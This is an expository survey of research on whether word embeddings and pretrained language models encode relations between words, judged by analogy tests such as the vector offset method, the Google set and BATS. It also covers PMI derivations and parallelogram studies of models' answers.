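# Do Pretrained Language Models Capture Relations Between Words? The Evidence from Analogy Tests

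## Relations between words, and what a correct analogy can show

Pretrained language models are neural networks that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how much these models also learn about relations between words. They usually test this with proportional analogies, which are statements of the form "a is to b as c is to d". A researcher gives the model many questions such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to ___", and the share it answers correctly is its analogy accuracy.

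Accuracy on analogy tests is hard to interpret. A model may answer "Italy" for "Rome" because it represents the relation "capital of" or because it exploits which words occur together in text. Most of the disagreement in this literature is about which of these a given score reflects.

### Relations and their properties

A relation is a link that many word pairs share. "Capital of" links Paris to France and Rome to Italy. The first word of each pair is the head and the second is the tail. Two other relations, hypernymy and meronymy, appear in almost every test. Hypernymy is the "kind of" relation. A robin is a kind of bird, so "bird" is a hypernym of "robin" and "robin" is a hyponym of "bird". The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines hypernymy by entailment, so that A is a hyponym of B if everything that is an A is also a B. Meronymy is the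 "part of" relation. A wheel is part of a car, so "wheel" is a meronym of "car" and "car" is a holonym of "wheel".

Many word pairs are linked only loosely. Coffee and cup go together because people drink one out of the other, and a model can reflect that with a single number for how related the two words are. This number is usually the same whichever word comes first, so it can't capture the direction of a relation like "kind of", since a robin is a kind of bird but a bird need not be a robin. Tests of relational knowledge neglect direction more often than any other property. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) calls a relation symmetric if it always still holds when the two words are swapped, as with antonyms (hot and cold) and synonyms (couch and sofa).

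A relation is transitive if it carries through a chain. For example, a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal. Researchers disagree about whether "part of" is transitive. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, treat it as non-transitive. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, argued that English uses "part of" for six different relations, and that a chain always holds if it keeps to one of them. A carburettor is part of an engine and the engine is part of a car, so the carburettor is part of the car. Simpson's arm is part of Simpson and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, yet the arm is not part of the department. On their account, the second chain fails because it switches from component of an object to member of a group. On either view, a question set that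 puts both senses under one "part of" label will contain chains that fail.

Relations also differ in how many partners a word can have. "Capital of" is close to one-to-one, with exceptions such as South Africa, which has three capitals. But "kind of" links hundreds of words, such as "robin" and "hawk", to the single word "bird". Similarly, Illinois has many cities, though Chicago is in only one state. If a test accepts only one answer to a question that has many correct ones, it will underestimate the model.

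Relational knowledge, then, means what a model has learned about which relation holds between two words, in which direction, and for which pairs.

### The three types of model

A static word embedding is one fixed vector, a list of perhaps 50 to 1,000 numbers, for each word. The best-known method, word2vec, trains a small classifier to tell a word's real neighbours in text from words drawn at random. In Jurafsky and Martin's (2024) example, "tablespoon of apricot jam", jam is a real neighbour of apricot and aardvark is a random word. Training moves the vector for apricot towards those of its neighbours and away from those of the random words, and researchers then keep only the vectors. GloVe and fastText are other static embeddings. Static embeddings are typically trained on Wikipedia, news or web pages. Because each word has a single vector, "bank" has the same vector whether it means the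 side of a river or a business that lends money.

Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. BERT learned from English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. A masked model computes a word's vector separately for each sentence, so "bank" can have different vectors when it means a riverside and when it means a financial institution.

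Causal models, such as GPT and Llama, predict the next word from the words before it. They learn from far larger collections of web pages, books and computer code, and most of today's chatbots are causal models with further training. The order of the text matters more for these models, because "Rome is the capital of Italy" trains them to produce "Italy" after "Rome" but not "Rome" after "Italy".

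None of these models receives a list of relations during pretraining. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, point out that next-word prediction rewards any statistical pattern that yields the right word. If a model can predict "Paris" just because it tends to follow "France" and "capital", the objective doesn't push the model to learn how the words are related.

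### Two meanings of "co-occurrence"

Sceptics often say that a model has "only memorised co-occurrence", which can mean two things. Direct co-occurrence is how often the two words of a pair appear near each other. Shared contexts are the extent to which two words appear near the same other words, even if they never appear near each other. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of "wrote", which appears directly beside "book" and "poem" but shares its contexts with "said" and "remarked".

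In the Paris example, direct co-occurrence links Rome to Italy, while shared contexts link Rome to Paris and Italy to France, because writers say similar things about capital cities and similar things about countries. The typical errors also differ. A model that relies on direct co-occurrence may name Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names often appear together, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a known failure of language models. A model that relies on shared contexts will complete the Paris example with a country, though possibly the wrong one.

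Raw counts are a poor measure of direct co-occurrence because common words appear near everything. Researchers therefore use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often chance alone would bring them together:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Suppose a text is divided into a million short windows, with Rome in 1,000 of them and Italy in 2,000. If the words were independent, they would appear together in about 2 windows. If they actually appear together in 64, that is 32 times the chance level, and the PMI is log₂ 32 = 5. A PMI of zero means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and each extra point doubles the ratio. Correcting for chance can reverse the ranking given by raw counts. In a small table of Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin work through, "information" appears with "data" 3,982 times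 and "cherry" with "pie" only 442 times, yet the PMI is 0.09 for the first pair and 4.38 for the second. PMI is biased toward very rare words, which tend to get very high values. It is also symmetric, so like any relatedness score, it doesn't capture the direction of a relation.

Similarity of context also fails to separate opposites from synonyms, because hot and cold appear in nearly the same sentences, and so do couch and sofa. Overall similarity between vectors has the same problem in newer models. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations*, a 2026 study of models including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, found that vector similarity hardly distinguished the relations, while a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations recovered antonymy almost perfectly in Llama. This is some evidence that a model can hold information about a relation that similarity measures miss.

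### From psychology to a test of machines

Psychologists and school examiners used analogy questions long before anyone gave them to language models. An early program, Argus, attempted them in 1965 with a small hand-built network of concepts, but could solve only the questions its programmer had anticipated. The geometric idea behind later tests goes back to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, whose 1973 work is summarised in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026). They placed concepts as points in a space of few dimensions and treated a relation as the step from one point to another. To solve "rat is to pig as goat is to what", one takes the same step from goat as from rat to pig, then finds the concept nearest to where it ends.

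Peter Turney, a computer scientist at Canada's National Research Council, did much to turn analogies into a test of what machines extract from text. His 2006 paper *Similarity of Semantic Relations* distinguished two kinds of similarity that an analogy can draw on. Attributional similarity holds between words with similar properties, such as dog and wolf. Relational similarity holds between pairs of words that are related in similar ways, such as dog:bark and cat:meow. The analogy mason:stone::carpenter:wood has both kinds, because a mason is rather like a carpenter and stone is rather like wood. The analogy traffic:street::water:riverbed has relational similarity without attributional similarity, since traffic is nothing like water.

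Researchers use different counts to measure similarity between words and similarity between relations. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010), a survey of the field, describes a table for each. The table for words has words as rows and the contexts around them as columns, while the table for relations has pairs of words as rows and the phrases that join them in text as columns. Turney's system used counts of the second kind and correctly answered 56% of 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the US college entrance test, on which applicants averaged 57%. After 2013 most researchers moved to word2vec and its successors, which learn a vector for each word, and looked for the relation in the offset, the difference between the vectors of the two words in a pair.

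### Four ways to arrive at "Italy"

A model that correctly completes Paris:France::Rome:? may have used the relation, identifying France as the country whose capital is Paris and then finding the country whose capital is Rome. It may instead have relied on direct co-occurrence and returned a word that often appears near Rome, making little or no use of Paris and France. It may have matched types, inferring from the example pair that the answer should be a country and choosing Italy as the most likely one. Or it may have memorized either the fact about Rome or the whole question. Memorizing the whole question is a realistic possibility because the word2vec team's public 2013 test set contains this item.

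Three changes to the question help distinguish these explanations. A researcher can use a new pair that is unlikely to appear in the training data, reverse one or both pairs, or swap the tail, pairing Rome with another capital's country. Reversing both pairs gives a fair question in the other direction, France:Paris::Italy:?, while reversing only one gives a false analogy, Paris:France::Italy:Rome, which a model should reject.

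| What the model used | New pair | Both pairs reversed | One pair reversed | Swapped tail (Rome:Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relation | Right, once it has the fact in any wording | Right | Rejects | Rejects |
| Direct co-occurrence | Right only if the two words often appear together | Names the city most tied to Italy, capital or not | Cannot tell it from the true analogy | Rejects |
| Matching types | Right type of word, right word only by luck | Some city | Rejects | Accepts |
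| A stored pair or question | Fails | Depends on the order it stored | Depends on the order it stored | Rejects |

These predictions are idealised, and a real model may mix all four. They show why no single change to the test is enough to answer the question. For example, a swapped tail catches only a model that matches types, while a model that relies on direct co-occurrence passes easily.

There is evidence that each of the shortcuts helps answer analogy questions. Turney tried solving the SAT questions by word similarity alone, comparing mason with carpenter and stone with wood but ignoring how mason relates to stone or carpenter to wood. The best of six similarity measures scored 35%, compared with 20% for guessing and 47% for an early version of the relational method. So matching words by similarity, which is close to matching types, beat chance without using relations.

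*Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared models' accuracy on factual questions with counts from pretraining text. On questions about films and songs, the best predictor of accuracy was how often the subject and the correct answer appeared together, though the partial correlations were moderate, at most 0.39. Accuracy also rose with the share of a subject's mentions that included the answer, so a fact that appears in much of the text about its subject is easier to learn than its count alone would suggest.

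Reversing the direction of analogy questions can cut scores sharply. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that accuracy on US cities and their states fell from 69% to 17% when the questions ran from state to city. Part of that drop must come from each state having many cities. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% on common capitals, where each country has one right answer. Linzen tested static vectors and traced much of the change to which words happen to lie near the answer, so a drop under reversal does not by itself show that a model uses direct co-occurrence.

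Memorization is harder to rule out, since few researchers can search all of a large model's training data. Liu and colleagues gave 846 analogy questions to six recent models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared their answers with people's. They think the models are unlikely to have simply copied, because many of the models' answers were ones no human participant had given. The models' most common answer to beggar:poverty::child:?, for instance, was "innocence". This counts against the idea that the models were recalling answers to familiar questions, but it has less bearing on pairs like Rome and Italy, which appear together all over the web.

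Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts. Zhang and colleagues made up countries, their capitals and the animals the cities were famous for, then trained LLaMA 3 and Gemma models further on them. One version of the training text stated each fact outright in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The other linked the names only indirectly, for example by giving several cities a colour each and then stating the colour of the capital, so that the right city appeared beside the country no more often than the wrong ones did. Both versions of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model answered every direct question correctly. When the researchers asked in reverse (which city is famous for its lion?), the model trained on plain statements scored 52.5% and the other 97.5%. On questions that needed two facts in a row, the scores were 38.8% and 92.5%. The experiment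 used only 20 pairs of facts and added them to finished models, so it cannot settle how much of a model's original knowledge is similarly shallow. It does show that a correct direct answer is weak evidence of what a model has learned. After training on the plain statements, the models gave the true capital about the same probability whether the sentence began "The capital city of Andoria is" or "The capital city of Andoria is not".

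## The vector offset test on word embeddings

The offset test takes Rumelhart and Abrahamson's idea that a relation is a step and applies it to word vectors. If the step, or offset, from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the one from "king" to "queen", then adding the man-to-woman offset to "king" should give a vector near "queen". Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that this works in the vectors a neural language model learns, and that each relation has its own offset. "King − man + woman ≈ queen" became the field's most famous example.

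### How the test picks an answer

To answer a:b::c:?, a program subtracts the vector of a from the vector of b, adds the result to the vector of c, and looks for the word nearest to the point where it lands. "Nearest" refers to cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The answer is the word d with the highest value of

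cos(d, b − a + c)

The program chooses from its whole vocabulary, often hundreds of thousands of words, so a random guess would almost never be right. The first test set had 8,000 questions, all about grammatical forms, such as good:best::smart:smartest. Using their best vectors, Mikolov and colleagues got 39.6% of them right.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the same calculation can be written without any offset. If all the vectors have length 1, which is how most researchers run the test, the winning word is also the one with the highest value of

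cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

In the famous example, the program looks for a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" and dissimilar to "man". All three terms compare single words, so they measure what Turney called attributional similarity. The two formulas always give the same answer, but the second makes it easier to see how the test can go wrong. One large similarity can be enough to give a word the highest score.

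Levy and Goldberg give the example London:England::Baghdad:?, where the sum is higher for Mosul, a large Iraqi city, than for Iraq. The similarities below come from vectors that list each word's PMI scores with the words around it.

| Candidate | Similarity to England | Similarity to London | Similarity to Baghdad | Sum | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
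| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Iraq is much more like England than Mosul is, since both are countries, but these similarities are so small that they hardly affect the sum. Mosul wins because it is a little closer to Baghdad. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed multiplying and dividing the similarities:

cos(d, c) × cos(d, b) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The formula compares similarities by their ratios rather than their absolute differences. Iraq's similarity to England is 58% higher than Mosul's, which outweighs Mosul's 18% higher similarity to Baghdad. On the Google test set, described below, the multiplicative formula raised the accuracy of word2vec vectors from 62.7% to 66.7% and that of the PMI vectors from 45.1% to 68.2%. The PMI vectors, which are built from word counts, thus did as well as word2vec. This result bears on where offsets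 come from, which is the subject of the next section.

### The Google set and BATS

Most of the published scores come from two collections of questions. The Google analogy set, which the word2vec team released in 2013, has 19,544 questions on 14 relations. Five relations are about the world: common capitals, all capitals, US cities and their states, currencies, and male and female words such as boy and girl. The other nine are mostly about grammatical forms, such as plurals and comparatives. The team listed word pairs for each relation and combined them into questions. The 506 questions on common capitals come from only 23 pairs, since each pair can be combined with 22 others.

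The questions are spread unevenly across relations. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, point out that the two capital categories make up 56.72% of the questions about the world. Accuracy also varies widely between relations. With word2vec vectors and the multiplicative formula, Levy and Goldberg got 90.5% on common capitals, 76.5% on male and female words, 57.0% on US cities, 24.3% on turning adjectives into adverbs and 14.6% on currencies. A single average over the set therefore depends heavily on how many questions each relation has.

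Gladkova and colleagues built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to correct this. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four groups of ten:

- inflections, such as student:students
- derivations, which make a new word from an old one, such as life:lifeless
- encyclopedic relations, which are facts about the world, such as Athens:Greece
- lexicographic relations, which are the ones found in dictionaries, such as hypernymy, meronymy, synonymy and antonymy

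Combining every pair in BATS with every other gives 2,450 questions per relation and 98,000 in all, although Gladkova and colleagues report a total of 99,200. BATS accepts any correct answer when a question has more than one, so both "mammal" and "canine" count as hypernyms of "dog".

BATS is much harder than the Google set: GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors they made by compressing a table of PMI scores. These averaged 22.1%, with much the same relations coming out easy and hard. Their accuracy on some of the relations was as follows.

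| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Athens:Greece | 77% |
| Regular plurals | student:students | 71% |
| Comparatives | strong:stronger | 61% |
| Opposites with two values | up:down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor:actress | 25% |
| Exact synonyms | sofa:couch | 16% |
| Hypernyms of animals | cat:feline | 10% |
| Other hypernyms | plum:fruit | 4% |
| Parts | car:engine | 3% |
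| Members | player:team | 0% |

Hypernymy and meronymy, two of the most familiar relations between words, score close to the bottom. Gladkova and colleagues found this puzzling because the same kinds of vectors do well on word similarity tests that use much the same relations. One plausible reason is that the offset from "plum" to "fruit" has a lot to do with food, so there is little reason to expect it to lead from "shirt" to "clothes". Low scores can also reflect the settings used to build the vectors. In pilot experiments, changing one compression parameter raised or lowered accuracy on individual relations by 40 to 50%, but no setting was best for every relation.

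Some analogy questions also have more good answers than a test can list. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, give the example trout:river::lion:?, to which a person might reasonably answer den, savanna, zoo or circus. Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, found that the standard test's assumptions about analogies often fail, both in medicine and in the existing test sets.

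### Why researchers exclude the input words

There is a rule in the standard test that the formula doesn't show. The program may not answer with a, b or c. Without this rule the method mostly fails, and a toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows why. Let

man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 1.3), king = (4, 1), queen = (4, 2.4)

The offset from man to woman is (0, 0.3) and the offset from king to queen is (0, 1.4). Both point straight up, so these vectors represent the relation as a perfectly consistent direction. Adding the man-to-woman offset to king gives (4, 1.3). The cosine between this point and each word is:

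| Word | Cosine with (4, 1.3) |
|---|---|
| king | 0.998 |
| queen | 0.975 |
| man | 0.891 |
| woman | 0.825 |

The nearest word is king, so the program would return "man is to woman as king is to king." Scaling all four vectors to length 1 first doesn't change this. If the input words are excluded, the program returns queen.

Excluding the input words also allows a wrong offset to pass the test. Suppose the program subtracts the man-to-woman offset instead of adding it, and arrives at (4, 0.7). King is again the nearest word and queen is again second, with a cosine of 0.933. With king excluded, the program still answers "queen".

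Real vectors behave in much the same way. When Linzen allowed the input words as answers on the Google set, the program returned c 93% of the time and b 5% of the time. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, ran the Google set with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and found that accuracy fell from 71.9% to 19.4%. Rogers and colleagues did the same for BATS, also with GloVe:

| Type of relation | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
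|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Encyclopedic | 26.3% | 10.8% |
| Lexicographic | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Derivations | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| All | 26.1% | 6.0% |

Excluding the three input words isn't unreasonable, since, as Linzen notes, a person who understands the task would also rule them out. But some of the accuracy comes from this hand-added rule, so a high score is weaker evidence that offsets are consistent than people took it to be. The rule also makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. Rogers and colleagues give the example snow:white::sugar:?, where the right answer is "white", which the program may not use.

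Researchers disagree about why the word nearest the predicted point is so often c itself. Rogers and colleagues and Schluter suggest that the words of a pair are often so close together that adding the offset between them barely moves c, as in the toy example, where the man-to-woman offset is short. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, argue that offsets in real embeddings are long enough, and think the problem is their direction. In word2vec, the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, and if the offset from c to d is long enough to reach d, the offset from a to b, which is of similar length, should be too.

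Their algebra is short if all the word vectors have length 1. The landing point is closer to d than to c only if

(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − cos(c, d)

where the dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. Suppose the two words of each pair are equally close to each other. Then both offsets have a squared length of 2 × (1 − cos(c, d)), and the condition becomes simply that the cosine between the two offsets must be above 0.5. It makes no difference how close the words in each pair are. In the word2vec vectors that Fournier and colleagues tested, the average cosine between offsets of the same relation was 0.295 for inflections and 0.031 for lexicographic relations. So offsets can agree with one another far more than chance would predict, as those for inflections do, and still be too inconsistent for the test to work without its extra rule.

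### How much the offset adds

If the answer is usually near c anyway, a program might do well on the test without using the offset. Linzen measured how well on three sets of word2vec vectors, using a few methods that deliberately left out or changed part of the calculation. One ignored a and b and returned the nearest neighbour of c. Another ignored only a and returned the word closest to b + c. A third subtracted the offset from c instead of adding it, as in the toy example above.

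On plurals, the nearest neighbour of c (for example, "banana") was the right answer 70% of the time, and moving from c in the wrong direction still gave the right answer 45% of the time. A high score on plurals is therefore weak evidence that the vectors represent "plural of" as a direction, since the singular and plural of a noun may simply lie close together.

But the plurals are the extreme case. For the vectors that did best overall, the full method scored 60%, against 31% for the method that left out a and 24% for the nearest neighbour of c. The full method beat every weakened version on every relation. On these vectors, the offset contributes more than half of the overall score.

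The offset's contribution did not rise with overall accuracy. Linzen compared three sets of vectors, trained on contexts of two, five or ten words on each side. The two-word vectors had the lowest overall score, at 53%, but that was 42 points higher than the score from always answering with the nearest neighbour of c. The ten-word vectors scored 58%, a gain of 33 points over the same baseline. Ranking the vectors by accuracy would have put the set with the most evidence of consistent offsets last. Linzen recommended reporting the nearest-neighbour score alongside the analogy score.

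Rogers and colleagues studied the same problem by sorting the BATS questions by the cosine similarity between c and the correct answer. With GloVe vectors, accuracy was 85.5% when the similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, 17.3% when it was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 1.3% when it was below 0.1. They conclude that the method works for whichever relations happen to hold between neighbouring words in a given embedding. No embedding can put all related words close together, because every word takes part in hundreds of relations.

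This is good evidence that closeness matters, but weaker evidence that the offset doesn't, because closeness and relation type are linked. For example, "follow" and "following" are close neighbours and also differ in a very regular way. Levy and Goldberg had already noticed that some closeness is necessary. When they scored candidates by direction alone, choosing the d for which d − c points most nearly the same way as b − a, accuracy on the Google set fell from 62.7% to 14.5%, because in the king example direction alone favours feminine words but not royal ones. If gender is the main difference between king and queen, the two words should otherwise be alike, so a good test can't ignore closeness.

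Rogers and colleagues tested the offsets more directly in a smaller experiment. They asked for the word that is to "marry" as "reacquire" is to "acquire", then repeated the question with nine other example pairs that add "re-" to a verb. Only apply:reapply led to "remarry". The others gave "fiancée", "betrothed", "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". "Remarry" often scored only slightly lower than the word chosen, for example 0.51 to 0.52 with engage:reengage. Since "marry" and "remarry" were the same each time, their closeness can't explain the different results, so the offsets of the ten pairs must differ. This is a single question about a relatively rare word, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

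The vectors contain some of the information that the offset misses. Rogers and colleagues tested LRCos, which trains a small classifier on example tails such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", then looks for a word that is close to "king" and that the classifier puts in the same class. It scored 44.3% on BATS, compared with 26.1% for the offset method, and did equally well whether or not the input words were allowed as answers. But LRCos doesn't use the pairing of heads and tails. It combines closeness to the given word with membership of the right class, which is very near to what the previous section called matching types. Its success shows that the vectors separate kinds of words well, but not that they represent the relation. Rogers and colleagues note that the method can't work for relations such as synonymy, where the answers don't form a class.

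### Measuring the offsets directly

Schluter gave a theoretical reason to doubt that offsets are consistent. Training on text puts words with shared contexts close together, so "Frenchman", "Spaniard" and "Dane" end up in one cluster and "French", "Spanish" and "Danish" in another. But the line from "Danish" to "Dane" need not run parallel to the line from "French" to "Frenchman". Swapping the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" would leave the average similarity between the words unchanged but make the analogies come out wrong. Schluter also warned against the well-known plots in which lines between related words run parallel. If the first words of the pairs form one cluster and the second words another, projecting them into two dimensions tends to produce such a picture even when the original offsets are not parallel.

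The argument may be too strong. "Dane" and "Danish" presumably share some contexts that "Frenchman" doesn't, such as sentences about Denmark, and training should pick these up. Fournier and colleagues designed a measurement to test whether these shared contexts produce consistent offsets.

One study took all the word pairs for one relation in BATS and computed the cosine between every two offsets. It then shuffled the second words, so that France was paired with Beijing and China with Paris, and computed the cosines again. If the vectors only separate countries from capitals, the shuffled offsets will be about as parallel as the true ones, because every offset still runs from the region of countries to the region of capitals. If the vectors also represent which capital belongs to which country, the true offsets should be more parallel.

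Fournier and colleagues summarise the comparison in a pairing consistency score. Roughly, it is the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the true offsets is higher than one drawn at random from the shuffled offsets. A score of 0.5 means that shuffling made no difference, and 1 means that the true offsets were always more parallel. This score doesn't depend on finding the nearest word, so the exclusion rule doesn't come into it and neither does the crowding of words around c. These are their results for word2vec vectors trained on Google News:

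| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The score is above 0.5 for all four types, so the embeddings contain some regular offsets, and the regularity is strong for inflections. The original finding was therefore partly right, although the analogy test behind it was bad. Critics of the test had sometimes implied that the finding was a mistake.

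For the relations that involve meaning, however, the regularity is slight. The encyclopedic offsets have an average cosine of 0.198, compared with 0.170 for shuffled pairs. Most of the agreement between "France to Paris" and "China to Beijing" therefore comes from countries and capitals lying in different regions of the embedding space, which is the matching-types explanation from the previous section. These cosines are averages over ten relations, including animal sounds and the colours of things, so capitals alone may well do better. GloVe vectors also did somewhat better, with 0.623 for encyclopedic relations and 0.550 for lexicographic ones.

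Relations and embeddings also rank differently under the direct measure. On the standard test, word2vec does better on encyclopedic relations (19.8%) than on derivations (15.8%), but its pairing consistency is higher for derivations. Numberbatch, an embedding that also draws on a database of general knowledge, scores only 36.0% on inflections in the standard test, compared with 68.6% for word2vec. But its pairing consistency on inflections is 0.924, the highest of the six embeddings that Fournier and colleagues compared. They recommend replacing the standard test with the direct measure.

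That seems right for testing whether an embedding represents relations as directions. Low pairing consistency for hypernymy shows that no single offset leads from a word to its hypernym, but the embedding could still represent the relation in a form that subtraction can't extract.

### Parallelograms and large language models

Psychologists have recently returned to the offset idea as a theory of how people solve analogies. In this theory, the four words of a perfect analogy a:b::c:d are the corners of a parallelogram. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) had earlier found that people's answers to analogy questions fit the parallelogram poorly. A simpler rule, the same as Linzen's nearest neighbour of c, predicted the full range of answers better. It ignores a and b and ranks words by their similarity to c.

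Liu and colleagues wondered whether the parallelogram is a bad theory or whether people are not very good at making up analogies. They took their 846 questions and the human answers from Peterson's study and put the same questions to six models. They also recruited 390 people to rate 4,048 completed analogies, drawn from 588 of the questions, on a scale from 1 to 7 for how similar the relation between c and d was to the relation between a and b.

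The raters slightly preferred the models' answers to people's. GPT-5-mini had the largest advantage, 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, and one of the six models, Qwen3-32B, had no significant advantage. Liu and colleagues then measured how well each answer completed a parallelogram, using the cosine between b − a and d − c in GloVe vectors. The better the models' answers fit the parallelogram compared with the human answers to the same question, the larger their advantage in the ratings. Similarity to c had no such effect, and if anything the models' advantage was smaller where their answers were closer to c. The raters also tended to prefer rarer words, but this did not explain the parallelogram effect.

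The models' advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues looked only at the most common answer to each question. Among those answers, no model did significantly better than people, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did slightly worse. The models had done better on average because they mostly gave the same few good answers, while people also gave many different weak ones. The most common answer made up 85% of the models' responses and 64% of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated partly because the researchers cut off the least likely words before sampling from the open models. The link between the parallelogram and the ratings also held among the most common answers.

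The results support a modest version of the parallelogram theory. People tend to prefer analogies that fit it, but the correlation between fit and rating is low, at 0.16 to 0.19 depending on the measure of fit. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to make known analogies into better parallelograms, the correlations rose only to 0.24 and 0.22. Similarity to c still predicted the full range of answers from people and models better than the parallelogram did, largely because the parallelogram does very badly on the few answers it misses.

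A good fit in GloVe space doesn't show that the language models find their answers by adding and subtracting vectors. GloVe is a separate set of vectors, built from counts of which words appear together, and none of the six models uses it. The fit depends only on the finished answer, so a model that replies "queen" gets the same score whether it added an offset, recalled a fact about kings or had seen the question before. People's answers can fit the parallelogram just as well, even though people don't use GloVe vectors.

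Liu and colleagues took each word's vector from every fourth layer of the four open models and checked whether parallelograms in those vectors predicted the ratings. They predicted the ratings much less well than parallelograms in GloVe did. The standardised effect was 0.193 for GloVe, 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and about 0.04 or less for the other three. Predictions were weaker still when the vectors came from the words within the analogy itself rather than from each word on its own. This counts against the idea that the models do better because their own vectors form neater parallelograms. But the check could detect only relations that appear as a plain difference between two word vectors, so it would miss a relation such as "capital of" if a model represented it in some other form.

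## Whether offsets come from word co-occurrence

On the Google set, vectors that simply list PMI scores did about as well as word2vec, so word2vec's offsets may come from word counts too. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out the connection in 2014. Word2vec learns two vectors for every word: a word vector for when it is the word in the middle, and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. Researchers usually throw the context vectors away after training, but the result depends on them. Levy and Goldberg took the quantity that word2vec maximises in training and solved for its maximum. At that point, for any word a and any neighbouring word w,

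a · w = PMI(a, w) − log k

Here a is the word vector, w is the context vector, and k is the number of random words compared with each real neighbour in training. In other words, word2vec compresses a huge table of PMI scores into short vectors whose products reproduce the scores.

This is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every score. A few hundred dimensions are not enough for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, so training favours accuracy on the most frequent pairs. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) measured the fit by comparing word2vec vectors with vectors computed directly from a PMI table of the same text. The average correlation over the 10,000 most common words was 0.643.

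### From counts to a parallelogram

Take the analogy a:b::c:d and ask how the vectors for a and b differ. Subtracting one equation from the other removes log k. It also removes the overall frequency of w, which is the same in both PMI scores, and leaves

(a − b) · w = log [ p(w|a) / p(w|b) ]

where p(w|a) is the probability of finding w near a. The same holds for c and d. So if

p(w|a) / p(w|b) ≈ p(w|c) / p(w|d)

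for every context word w, then a − b and c − d have nearly the same product with every context vector. Since the context vectors point in enough directions to cover the whole space, the two offsets must be nearly the same, and the four words form a parallelogram. The team that built GloVe conjectured this condition in 2014. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved it for vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly, and showed that it works in both directions: if the offsets are equal, the ratios must be equal too.

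Suppose someone collects 10,000 neighbouring words for each of man, woman, king and queen, and counts how often three particular words appear among them. The counts in this example are invented.

| Context word | man | woman | king | queen | man ÷ woman | king ÷ queen | log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 240 | 60 | 160 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| she | 30 | 240 | 10 | 80 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −3 |
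| throne | 2 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the vectors were lists of PMI scores for these three words, man − woman and king − queen would both be (2, −3, 0). "Throne" is fifty times as common near "king" as near "man", but its entry in both offsets is 0 because it is equally common near both words of each pair. Real counts are less regular. If the text also discusses the band Queen, "guitar" might appear 20 times near "queen" and twice near each of the others. The ratio for "guitar" would then be 1 for man and woman but 1/10 for king and queen, so the offsets would no longer match.

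The parallelogram depends almost entirely on shared contexts. This table leaves out how often "king" appears next to "queen". The full condition includes that count, because "king" and "queen" are themselves context words, but it affects only a few rows out of tens of thousands.

### Why the ratios might match

The derivation does not explain why the ratios should match in ordinary text, or why the offsets still hold when the vectors fit the counts so loosely.

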